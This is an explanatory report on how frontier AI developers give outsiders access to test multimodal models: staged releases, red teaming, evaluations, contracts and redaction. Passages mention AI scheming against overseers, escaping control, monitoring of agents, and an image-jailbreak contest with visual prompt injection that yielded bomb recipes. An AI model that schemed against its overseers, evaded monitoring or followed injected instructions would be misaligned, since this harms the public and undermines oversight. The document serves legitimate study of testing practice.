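# Who may test the image, audio and video abilities of frontier AI models

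## What multimodal models do and what outside testing means

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. Nearly all leading general-purpose models are multimodal to some degree. A user can photograph a broken boiler and ask what is wrong with it, or upload a recorded lecture and ask for notes. These abilities bring their own risks. A model that reads photographs might identify a stranger, and one that speaks might imitate somebody's voice.

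The most capable models are called frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for general-purpose models that are at most a year behind the state of the art. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep most of their frontier models on their own servers. Outsiders can test whatever a company has released, but they need its consent to test a model before release or without the usual restrictions. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Outside knowledge of how a model handles pictures and sound therefore depends a good deal on who gets access from the developer, when, and to which version.

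### From photograph to answer

Suppose someone photographs the label on a medicine bottle and sends the picture to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a typed question about the daily dose. Neural networks calculate with numbers, so the picture must first be converted into them. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this starts with software covering the image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. If the photograph is 1,024 pixels on each side, it needs 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in all. OpenAI then multiplies by 1.2 and bills the picture as 1,229 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. A text token is a word or a piece of one, so the typed question comes to perhaps a dozen tokens.

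Each patch becomes a long list of numbers, and so does each piece of the question. OpenAI has not published the inner design of GPT-6 Astra, but *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes the next steps in one common design. Text, pixel patches and sound become tokens in a single vocabulary, and the same layers of the network process them together. Those layers use self-attention, a calculation that adjusts the numbers for one token using the numbers for others. The patches that show the printed figures can therefore affect the numbers for the word "dose" in the question. The network then produces its reply one token at a time.

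Separate software checks the network's inputs and outputs. OpenAI blocks users from submitting CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. For spoken conversations with GPT-4o, released in 2024, the company transcribed the user's speech and the model's, ran a classifier over the transcripts, and cut off the reply if the classifier found certain kinds of harmful content. Other restraints are part of the network itself. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a person by their voice. The word "safeguards" covers refusal training, filters and the monitoring of users' behaviour over time.

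Other companies divide their inputs differently. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 tokens. For Gemini, Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives rates of 32 tokens per second of audio and 263 per second of video, or 1,920 tokens for a minute of speech and 15,780 for a minute of video. The video rate is for a method that samples still frames at regular intervals, so an event between two frames may never reach the network. Newer Gemini models can instead move through a video selectively, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

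An image can lose detail before the model processes it. At one of OpenAI's detail settings, software shrinks a photograph from 2,048 pixels square to 1,600 before cutting it into patches, which makes small print harder to read. Two testers who send the same photograph at different settings are therefore running slightly different tests.

### One network or several

A developer can build a talking assistant without a multimodal network by connecting separate models in sequence. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, a language model answers in text, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. The language model receives only the words, not the speaker's tone or background sounds such as a siren. This design helps testers, who can read the text passed between the models and test each model separately.

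GPT-4o instead uses a single network, trained end to end on text, vision and audio, to process every input and output, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards.) The network answered speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly the pace of human conversation. On rare occasions during testing, it also imitated the user's own voice without being asked. A chain whose synthesiser has only a few preset voices could not have done this. OpenAI responded by adding a classifier that ends the conversation if the output voice differs from the approved ones.

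Many models fall somewhere between a chain and a single network. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) sorts them by how early they combine modalities. In late fusion, engineers attach a separate image encoder to a finished language model. Leaving aside the part that produces the output, the formula is LLM(P(E(m))). The encoder E turns the picture m into a set of features, a thin connecting layer P translates those features into numbers the language model can use, and the language model processes them. Mid-fusion keeps the separate encoders but feeds their features into a network built to handle several modalities jointly. Early fusion has no separate encoders, and one transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives every modality as tokens in a shared space.

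The comparison by An and colleagues covers only models whose design is open or documented, and includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. For the models that matter most here, an outside tester usually has to work from behaviour without knowing which design the model uses.

### Inputs, outputs and the product around the model

Reading images and making them are separate abilities, and many models have only the first.

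| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | text, images, audio, video | text, images, audio |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | text, images, audio, video | text |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | text, images | text |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | text, images | text |

The newest model in a family sometimes handles fewer modalities than an older one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists audio and video as unsupported, although GPT-4o handled both two years earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the model as natively multimodal, but the model answers only in text.

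A user of GPT-6 Astra can still ask for a picture of a cat and get one, because the model passes the request to a separate image generator and the picture comes back through the same interface. The difference between a model and a product matters here. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as the trained algorithm at the core, and a system as one or more models together with the software, hardware and interfaces around them. A product is a system in the hands of users. Someone who tests the pictures a user gets through GPT-6 Astra is testing the image generator and whatever filters surround it. Google's documents make the same division. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has separate entries for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's leading model, and for the company's image, music and video generators.

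A product can also offer fewer abilities than its underlying model has. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists audio files among the video-generation model's inputs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, which documents a version for business customers, lists audio as unsupported. A tester with only the cloud version cannot examine how the model responds to sound.

The gap is often temporary because developers favour staged release, opening a model or feature to successively larger groups of users. OpenAI held back image input from the general public when it launched GPT-4 in 2023, and it first released GPT-4o with only text output. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to governments and trusted partners in its Fairwind Program, as Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported in October 2026.

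### Why typed prompts are not enough

A tester who can only type has to read the medicine label and tell the model what it says, for example that it allows eight tablets in 24 hours. The network receives no image patches, so its answer can't show how it processes them. Text-only tests therefore miss the ordinary mistakes that OpenAI warns its models may make, such as misreading rotated text, confusing solid with dashed lines on a graph, getting chess positions wrong and miscounting objects. They also leave some safety questions unanswered. To learn whether a model will name the man in a photograph, a tester has to show it the photograph. Asking the model in words what it would do yields only a prediction, which may be wrong.

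Text tests still give some information about other modalities, because a model trained on several modalities together can apply what it learned in one to another. When OpenAI converted its written safety tests into speech, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 95% for the written versions. OpenAI could measure this small drop only by playing audio to the model, and the audio it used was synthetic speech. It also reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards.

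### Red teaming and capability evaluation

Outside testing takes two main forms. The first, external red teaming, is open-ended testing by people outside the developer who try to find harmful behaviour or unexpected abilities. Most work as individuals, and the developer picks them for what they know. For example, a chemist probes for dangerous chemistry, and a Swahili speaker tests the safeguards in Swahili. Ahmad and colleagues consider such testing particularly useful where a model has new modalities or forms of interaction and no reliable benchmark exists yet.

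A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, scored in a fixed way. Specialised organisations run many of these tests. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for scheming, where an AI system games the people and controls overseeing it to reach a goal. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works to prevent engineered pandemics, tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. Governments also test models, through the UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Both bodies have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

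The two forms can inform each other. OpenAI built several of its scored tests for GPT-4o from red teamers' findings. The two forms can also cover quite different parts of a model, as they did with GPT-4o. More than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on it from March to June 2024. The first ten had an early version that took in and produced speech and text. Later groups also worked with images, and the last group held live conversations through the iPhone app, with audio and video as input and speech as output.

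METR and Apollo Research tested the model after the text-only launch. METR ran it through 86 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and similar fields, and found no significant gain over GPT-4. Apollo Research used 14 tasks on self-awareness and reasoning about others' beliefs, and judged catastrophic scheming unlikely. OpenAI notes that the outside organisations' assessments focused on text and vision. This focus is reasonable, since an AI system would use text commands to break into a server. But METR's result is not evidence about the model's voice, which only the red teamers and OpenAI's staff had examined.

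### Versions, access and permission

Testers seldom work on exactly the model that the public will use. They may get a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training, and later training can change its behaviour. For dangerous subjects, a developer may supply a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests, because refusals would hide what the model knows. OpenAI made one for its biology tests of GPT-4o, in which experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned them help from the internet, the ordinary model or the helpful-only model.

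Even a model that never refuses may perform below its full ability in a test. Elicitation means getting a model to show that full ability, for instance by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. Apollo Research made only a modest elicitation effort on the tasks that required GPT-4o to act, so GPT-4o's low scores on those tasks are weaker evidence of inability than they look.

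Testers' access to the model's internals also varies. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the whole model, including the numbers that training produced.

Some people test a system without an invitation, using an ordinary account, and risk that the company will suspend or sue them. A safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want developers and policymakers to adopt such protections for testers who follow established good practice.

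## Which users get image, audio and video features first

In a staged release, a company opens a new feature to one group after another. Its own staff try the feature first. Testers the company has picked come next, then perhaps a single business partner, an alpha group (people who try an unfinished feature), paying subscribers, and developers who use the application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests directly to the model. Companies skip stages and change their order, and one model's text, speech and image features can be at different stages.

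Each group can discover only what its access permits and what its members have some reason to try.

| Group | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Abilities of the unrestricted model, including some the public will never see | Uses that nobody at the company thought of |
| Invited testers | Harmful behaviour in the fields they know | Faults that appear only among many users, or after later training |
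| A single partner | Faults in the daily use of one product | Deliberate misuse, and uses outside the partner's business |
| Alpha group | The range of ordinary requests | Rare faults and determined attacks |
| Subscribers | Rare faults, and tricks that spread quickly | What the model does without the product's safeguards |
| API developers | Error rates over thousands of trials | Problems in features and filters that only the app has |

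### GPT-4's image input

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 on text and images together in 2022, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). When the model launched in March 2023, ChatGPT subscribers and developers who came off a waiting list could send it only text. OpenAI gave image input to one partner. It also published GPT-4's scores on academic vision tests, which nobody without image access could rerun.

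The partner was Be My Eyes, a Danish startup. It connects blind people with volunteers who help them identify a product or find their way through an airport, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*. Its new tool, Be My AI, sent a user's photograph to GPT-4 and returned a description. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers used it from March to early August 2023. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested 25,000 descriptions a day.

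That growth made rare faults easier to find. A fault that appears in one of every 100,000 descriptions would turn up about every four days at 25,000 descriptions a day. The original 200 testers, asking at the same rate per person, would have needed more than ten months to see it once, roughly twice as long as their pilot lasted.

Testers can report only the mistakes they notice, and a blind tester often has no way to compare a description with the picture, so some mistakes probably went unreported. One tester did report that the model had very confidently listed a menu item that did not exist. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, used the tool in a hotel bathroom to tell shampoo, conditioner and shower gel apart. He said in a July 2023 article carried by Deccan Herald that it had once described buttons on a remote control that weren't there. OpenAI writes that errors became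 noticeably rarer and less severe during the pilot, but it gives no error rate. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer.

OpenAI also ran a three-month alpha with more than a thousand testers, and learned mainly from what they asked for. Its staff sampled the traffic from July and August 2023 and found that 20% of the prompts requested a general explanation or description, with questions such as "who is this?" When they looked more closely, they found requests for diagnoses and treatment advice, and several kinds of privacy problem. They also searched for prompts like "solve this puzzle" to see how often people wanted help with CAPTCHAs. Only OpenAI could see the overall pattern, because each tester saw only their own conversations.

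Some people got early access by luck. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was testing image reading on some of its Bing users. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, discovered without being notified that his Bing chatbot could read pictures. He photographed the condiments in a refrigerator, asked for recipes, and got one for "whipped cream soda". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the tool a CAPTCHA. Its reply correctly identified both obscured words and included a note that CAPTCHAs exist to keep out bots like itself.

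Kapoor's test was unusual for an early user. Most people want help with a menu or a fridge and have no reason to attack the model or to repeat a question with slight changes. The experts whom OpenAI recruited for red teaming did both. They showed the model two state flags and asked which state to move to, then swapped the flags and found that it favored whichever came first. It also sometimes praised a lesser-known hate group when they showed it the group's symbol. The 16,000 blind users in a pilot could easily have used the model for years without discovering either problem.

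On 25 September 2023 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise subscribers would get image input within two weeks. Developers got it through the API in November, as OpenAI announced at its first developer conference. Independent researchers who needed to run large sets of pictures through GPT-4 had therefore waited about eight months longer than those who worked with text. The wider public soon produced its own examples. In one, reported in *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*, a user photographed a pole crowded with parking signs, gave the day and time, and asked about parking there. The model read the signs correctly and replied that the driver could park for one hour from 4 p.m.

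### GPT-4o, one ability at a time

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that took in text and images and answered only in text. The other modalities still needed work on infrastructure, usability and safety, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). Ordinary users first got these modalities eleven weeks to more than ten months after that release.

| Ability | First ordinary users | Later groups | API |
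|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image input, text output | 13 May 2024 | | 13 May 2024 |
| Spoken conversation | 30 July 2024, a small group of Plus subscribers | All Plus and Team subscribers from 24 September; the EU on 22 October | 1 October 2024 |
| Live video and screen sharing | 12 December 2024, Team and most Plus and Pro subscribers | Subscribers in the EU in 2025 | Planned in October 2024, without a date |
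| Image output | 25 March 2025, free and paying users | Enterprise and Edu customers afterwards | 23 April 2025 |

OpenAI planned to start the voice alpha in late June. It postponed the start to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content and prepare its servers for millions of users, according to a company post that OODA Loop quotes. When the alpha began, VentureBeat reported that it was unclear how OpenAI was choosing participants. Their selection affects how reassuring an alpha without scandals is. A group made up mostly of American programmers, for example, would reveal little about how the model handles Scottish accents or elderly callers.

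Access also depended on where people lived. The September release of Advanced Voice left out the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. OpenAI never fully explained this, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to places that "require additional external review" in a post that Windows Central reproduces. British subscribers got the feature later that month, according to Neowin (2024). EU subscribers waited until 22 October, and before then could reach it only through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024). A researcher in Paris without a VPN therefore waited four weeks longer for the public version than one in America. Live video also arrived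 late in Europe, as The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe* reports.

Subscribers run their own tests of new features. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) showed ChatGPT his chickens over live video, told it their names, and found that it could identify each of them later in the conversation. This is good evidence that the model could do this at least once, but almost no evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

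Image output took the longest to reach the public. Some of OpenAI's invited testers had worked with it by June 2024, nine months before the public did. In the first week of public access, more than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). No team of invited testers can approach that volume, and so many users find things quickly. Android Authority reported that soon after Google widened access to image generation in Gemini 2.0 Flash in March 2025, users discovered that the model was very good at removing watermarks. Watermarks protect photographers' work, and anyone with a stock photograph could stumble on this way to misuse the model.

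### GPT-Live and the difference between app and API

OpenAI's current voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, reached the ChatGPT app on 8 July 2026. They can listen and speak at the same time, and they pass harder questions to a separate reasoning model. Fortune (2026) reported their arrival in the desktop app on 23 July. Developers did not get GPT-Live-1 in the API until 10 September, so for nine weeks most outsiders who wanted to test it had to hold the conversations themselves.

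The features users could test also depended on whether they paid. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, free accounts got the mini model, which could call only a fast version of GPT-5.5, while paying users got GPT-Live-1 and could choose a version that reasons for longer. At launch, neither model supported live video or screen sharing, which OpenAI kept in its older voice modes. Google's Gemini Live already offered both features alongside continuous conversation.

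The API made large tests affordable. GPT-Live-1 costs $0.05 per minute there, so a thousand five-minute conversations cost $250, plus the cost of the reasoning model. But the system available through the API is somewhat different. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests of the voice models as ChatGPT uses them, with OpenAI's own models doing the harder work. OpenAI notes that this work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says developers may connect GPT-Live-1 to another company's model. The July results provide little evidence about how safe such a combination is.

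OpenAI's earlier releases had similar differences. Developers who use its 2025 image model can set the moderation filter to "low", which blocks less. Two voices, Cedar and Marin, were available only in the API when OpenAI introduced them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024), the company had outside red teamers test the API separately before opening GPT-4o's speech to developers, and they found no high-risk gaps that its existing safeguards missed. Separate testing was sensible because a result from the app may not hold in the API, or vice versa.

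An API can have its own access restrictions. OpenAI required some developers to verify their organisation before they could use the image model. Microsoft, which sold the same model through its Azure cloud service, limited it to customers who had applied for access.

### Abilities that policy switches off

Some abilities never reach the public even though the model has them. In 2023, GPT-4 could recognise public figures in photographs. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told a reporter that it could identify Sam Altman but not other people at the company. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse requests to identify people, and in the company's own tests the release version refused more than 98% of them. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* found that the public version wouldn't name even famous people, or say whether two photographs showed the same person.

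A subscriber who got that refusal could not tell whether GPT-4 was unable to name the person or was restricted from doing so. Mosen had more evidence because he had used the tool before the restriction. In the summer of 2023, it stopped describing people's faces to him and instead gave a message that they had been obscured for privacy reasons.

The method of restriction matters to testers. If software blurs a face before the picture reaches the network, no prompt can make the network recognise it. Refusal training leaves the ability in place, so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) might bring it out. Be My Eyes users could encounter either blurred faces or missing descriptions, according to Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023).

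Copying voices is another restricted ability. By September 2023 OpenAI had a speech model that could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. ChatGPT users could only choose from five voices made with professional actors, but Spotify could use the technology to translate podcasts into other languages in the podcasters' own voices, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). Three years later the arrangement is much the same. ChatGPT offers nine preset GPT-Live voices, and a business that wants a custom voice in the API has to ask OpenAI's sales team whether it is eligible.

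OpenAI restricted what GPT-4o would do with other people's voices as well as its own. According to OpenAI, an early version refused 83% of the speaker-identification requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. During the voice alpha, the company also told the model not to sing, as a precaution against reproducing copyrighted music, so alpha testers could test only how reliably it refused to sing.

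Companies can reverse these decisions without retraining a model, so a finding that a product refuses some kind of picture holds only while the policy stays in place. OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL-E, was much stricter about pictures of public figures than GPT-4o was when its image generation launched in March 2025. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had chosen not to block images of adult public figures and let people opt out instead. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at the company, argued that employees of AI labs should not decide what people may create. The Decoder suggested that competition may have played a part, since xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, imposed fewer restrictions on images.

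### Describing a face and naming its owner

The restriction on faces hurt blind users most. Be My AI's testers wanted to know what they and the people they met looked like, which sighted people can learn by looking around in public or in a mirror. Be My Eyes said that without such descriptions, blind people find it harder to check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs or social media. Mosen thought he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. One tester wrote about how much it had meant to get descriptions of relatives, including some who had died.

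Letting a chatbot name strangers is more dangerous than letting it describe their faces. According to Understanding AI, until recently nobody could recognise strangers across a whole society. A popular chatbot could give that power to anyone with a phone. Illinois and European countries also require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, such as a faceprint. Agarwal warned that the model might invent a name when shown someone who is almost famous.

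A description such as "a woman with grey hair, smiling" does much less to expose a stranger. The main objections are that the model may misjudge a person's gender or emotional state, and may do so more often for some groups. Those are good reasons to measure its errors and warn users about them, but weaker reasons to withhold descriptions altogether from people who can't see the face.

Be My Eyes made the same distinction. It asked for basic descriptions and accepted that identification raised legal questions that would take longer to settle. By the public launch in September 2023, OpenAI was designing safeguards to let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone. It also hoped to eventually find a way for blind people to identify others, as sighted people do.

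## How developers choose outside testers and set the terms

Blind people were among the first outsiders to use GPT-4's image input because OpenAI had chosen Be My Eyes as its partner. If it had chosen a hospital chain, the early findings might have been about medical images such as X-rays. Developers choose nearly everyone who tests a model before release. They also usually decide what those people examine, what contract they sign and how much of their work the public can read. OpenAI has published its procedure and parts of its contracts. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its varied work with outside testers.

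### Priorities and expertise

According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company's own staff set the first testing priorities because they know most about what a new model can probably do. Outside testers can later refine or add to these priorities. The staff begin with threat modelling, working out who could use the model to harm whom, and how. For example, a fraudster could use a talking model to phone a pensioner in her grandson's voice. To test for that, a company needs people who understand fraud and people who can judge whether two voices match.

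The kind of model affects the choice of experts. Ahmad and colleagues explain that for GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For its image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave more weight to experience with misleading pictures and with bias in how images represent people.

Even when a field is on the list, its visual side may get little attention. OpenAI's sample questions for medical testing cover the model's general abilities and limits, overconfidence and invented citations. A doctor could investigate all of these using text alone, but a radiologist would also want to know whether the model confuses the left and right lungs in an image. The sample question on privacy, whether someone could use the model to reveal private information, is broad enough to cover a holiday photograph that gives away an address.

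The variety of voices and accents among OpenAI's red teamers for GPT-4o helped the company build tests of how well the model worked for different speakers. A phonetician can predict which sounds a model will misrecognize and write sentences that check for them, which even a varied group of speakers can't do.

### The routes in

Individual experts can apply to join a standing network of testers. In 2023, OpenAI invited experts in fields including child safety, biometrics and linguistics to apply to its Red Teaming Network. A network lets a company call on a specialist quickly, but members aren't guaranteed a part in any particular test.

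OpenAI separates red teaming from what it calls third-party assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of the latter:

- In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods to a question such as whether the model can carry out a cyberattack.
- In a methodology review, outsiders examine the company's tests instead of running their own.
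- In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey about how it did.

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio routinely carry out independent evaluations. For GPT-5, outside organisations examined long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and hacking. OpenAI did not define any of these subjects by modality, but an evaluator's method can still involve images. For example, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks OpenAI mentions, uses images in its questions.

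OpenAI's example of a methodology review involves gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download. The company had retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers. It adopted some of their recommendations and gave written reasons for rejecting others. A review like this costs much less than a second experiment, but reviewers see how a model handles pictures only if the company's own tests included some.

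For the third form, OpenAI gave biology experts a helpful-only model and let them invent their own scenarios. The experts scored how much its answers would help a novice and, separately, an expert like themselves. The same format would suit a radiologist with a folder of scans or a forensic analyst with a set of doctored photographs.

Developers also hire outsiders because their own teams lack people or skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this supplementation. A contractor hired for this reason adds to the company's own testing and has less reason to question the company's conclusions.

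Paid competitions choose testers by results instead of credentials. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where anyone can attack AI models. Some of those models are unreleased, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the arena. In March 2025 Gray Swan (2025) announced a contest for attacks that use images. Its subjects included weapons, privacy violations and visual prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model into an image. Over about a month, contestants competing for $60,000 in prizes made 14,448 successful attacks on six models, according to Croft's *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*. The winner got a model to email nail-bomb recipes.

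That comes to about $4 in prize money per successful attack, so a contest is a cheap way to collect attacks on image input. It is a poor way to find ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a blood-pressure chart, because reporting them doesn't win a prize. Speech and video also get less attention. The weekly contest in the Gray Swan arena covers chat, images, agents and reasoning, but has no separate category for speech or video. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced its largest prize pool so far, offered with leading AI labs, and a new format for people of all backgrounds. That may well attract radiographers and sound engineers, but an open contest can't ensure that any enter. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults in a company's products, have the same weakness.

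Product partners get early access because they have users the developer wants to reach. They are the testers most likely to work with pictures or speech all day. They also want the product to launch, which gives them a reason to tolerate its faults. Ahmad and colleagues recognise a related problem with red teamers, who get a head start on rivals who have to wait for access if they also have a research project or a business.

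Other developers use some of the same routes. Google DeepMind pays outside testers and lets them choose their own methods, from open-ended red teaming to automated tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Anthropic has METR review parts of its risk reports, and METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, according to METR's *Updates*. Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control, a question that has little to do with images or speech.

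xAI's answers have changed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), published in July, the company said it had commissioned no independent organisation to test its model for dangerous abilities before release. By November the institute was recording an answer that it had commissioned outside testing. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it would share its model with independent evaluators but preferred not to name them. Readers can't judge the expertise of an evaluator whose name they don't know, or ask whether it ever looked at images.

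### Contracts and secrecy

OpenAI's outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything confidential. Under contract excerpts that the company published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, anything an assessor discovers by using those models, and the terms of the contract. Assessors may use their findings in research, but OpenAI must approve the text in writing before they publish it. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

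The contract's definition of an unreleased model includes individual versions and snapshots. Suppose a tester records an early version of a voice model imitating her voice, and OpenAI fixes the fault before releasing the model. On a plain reading of the contract, her recording is still confidential because it came from a snapshot OpenAI never released. She can publish tests of the public version, but they wouldn't show the fault.

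Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a new way around a model's safeguards could help criminals before the developer fixes it. AI companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. And evaluators' own security sometimes fails. In 2026, according to OpenAI, the testing firm Irregular misconfigured an environment it meant to isolate, so the models inside could reach the public internet. METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

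These are much stronger reasons to withhold a working attack, a piece of code or a training method than to withhold an error rate. Knowing how often a model misreads handwriting, for example, would be very useful to a pharmacist but of little use to a criminal.

Evaluators also need secrecy, because a developer that has seen the test pictures could train its next model on them, and a high score would then mean little. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it neither logs nor keeps the inputs and outputs of outside tests, although testers share examples when both sides agree. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that, in one case, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". OpenAI offers to retain no data if evaluators ask, but says this isn't always possible with new models or products, which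 could easily include a new voice feature.

### Briefing the testers and collecting findings

In its briefing for red teamers, OpenAI may describe the model, its known limits, its safeguards and the subjects the company most wants them to examine. If the company is looking for unfamiliar risks, it often gives open-ended instructions. For a more structured test, it can specify the threat and how to report the findings.

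Specialist evaluators now get more technical advice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says the company gives them guidance on elicitation and asks those who measure abilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. A Codex baseline is useful for hacking tests, but it won't show how well a voice assistant works in a noisy kitchen.

The playbook also lists what a good report should state, including the model's settings, tools and safeguards, the effort the evaluators spent, and their checks for misleading results. It has no entry for image resolution, audio quality or video frame rate, so evaluators could follow the list exactly and still omit details that others need to repeat a multimodal test.

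Red teamers usually record a finding as a prompt and the model's output, with a category, a risk rating and an explanation. This works well for text, but when GPT-4o unexpectedly imitated a user's voice, a transcript could have looked normal because the fault was in the sound. Ahmad and colleagues accept that record-keeping will have to change as conversations grow longer and involve more modalities.

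OpenAI's staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. They also turn some findings into repeatable tests. Red teamers who worked on DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like theirs, then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused them or made them acceptable.

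The red teamers' work can therefore affect a product long after they have left, but only if the company recognises that a finding matters. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and developers may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. If a blind tester thinks a refusal to describe a face is a serious fault and the company thinks it is a safeguard, the company's view prevails.

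### Who may publish and who may redact

OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include about outside tests. It told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators any summary it plans to publish. Evaluators need OpenAI's permission to publish results from before a model's release, but they can publish their own independent tests of a public model without it. At Google DeepMind, company experts receive the outside testers' analyses and raw data, rate how serious the harms are and write the reports.

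OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to correct errors and protect secrets, and it has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. But when a company can edit a report, readers need some way to tell whether it cut anything important. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

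METR accepted stricter terms a few months later. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information, CNA reported. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions.

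This last condition seems to be the most damaging. A short summary is still useful if its writers can warn readers about what is missing. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the findings were mild or heavily edited. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### The November 2026 assessments

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for longer assessments of its internal models and safeguards. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

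| Organisation | What it will examine | Published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access only to agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not settled |
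| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
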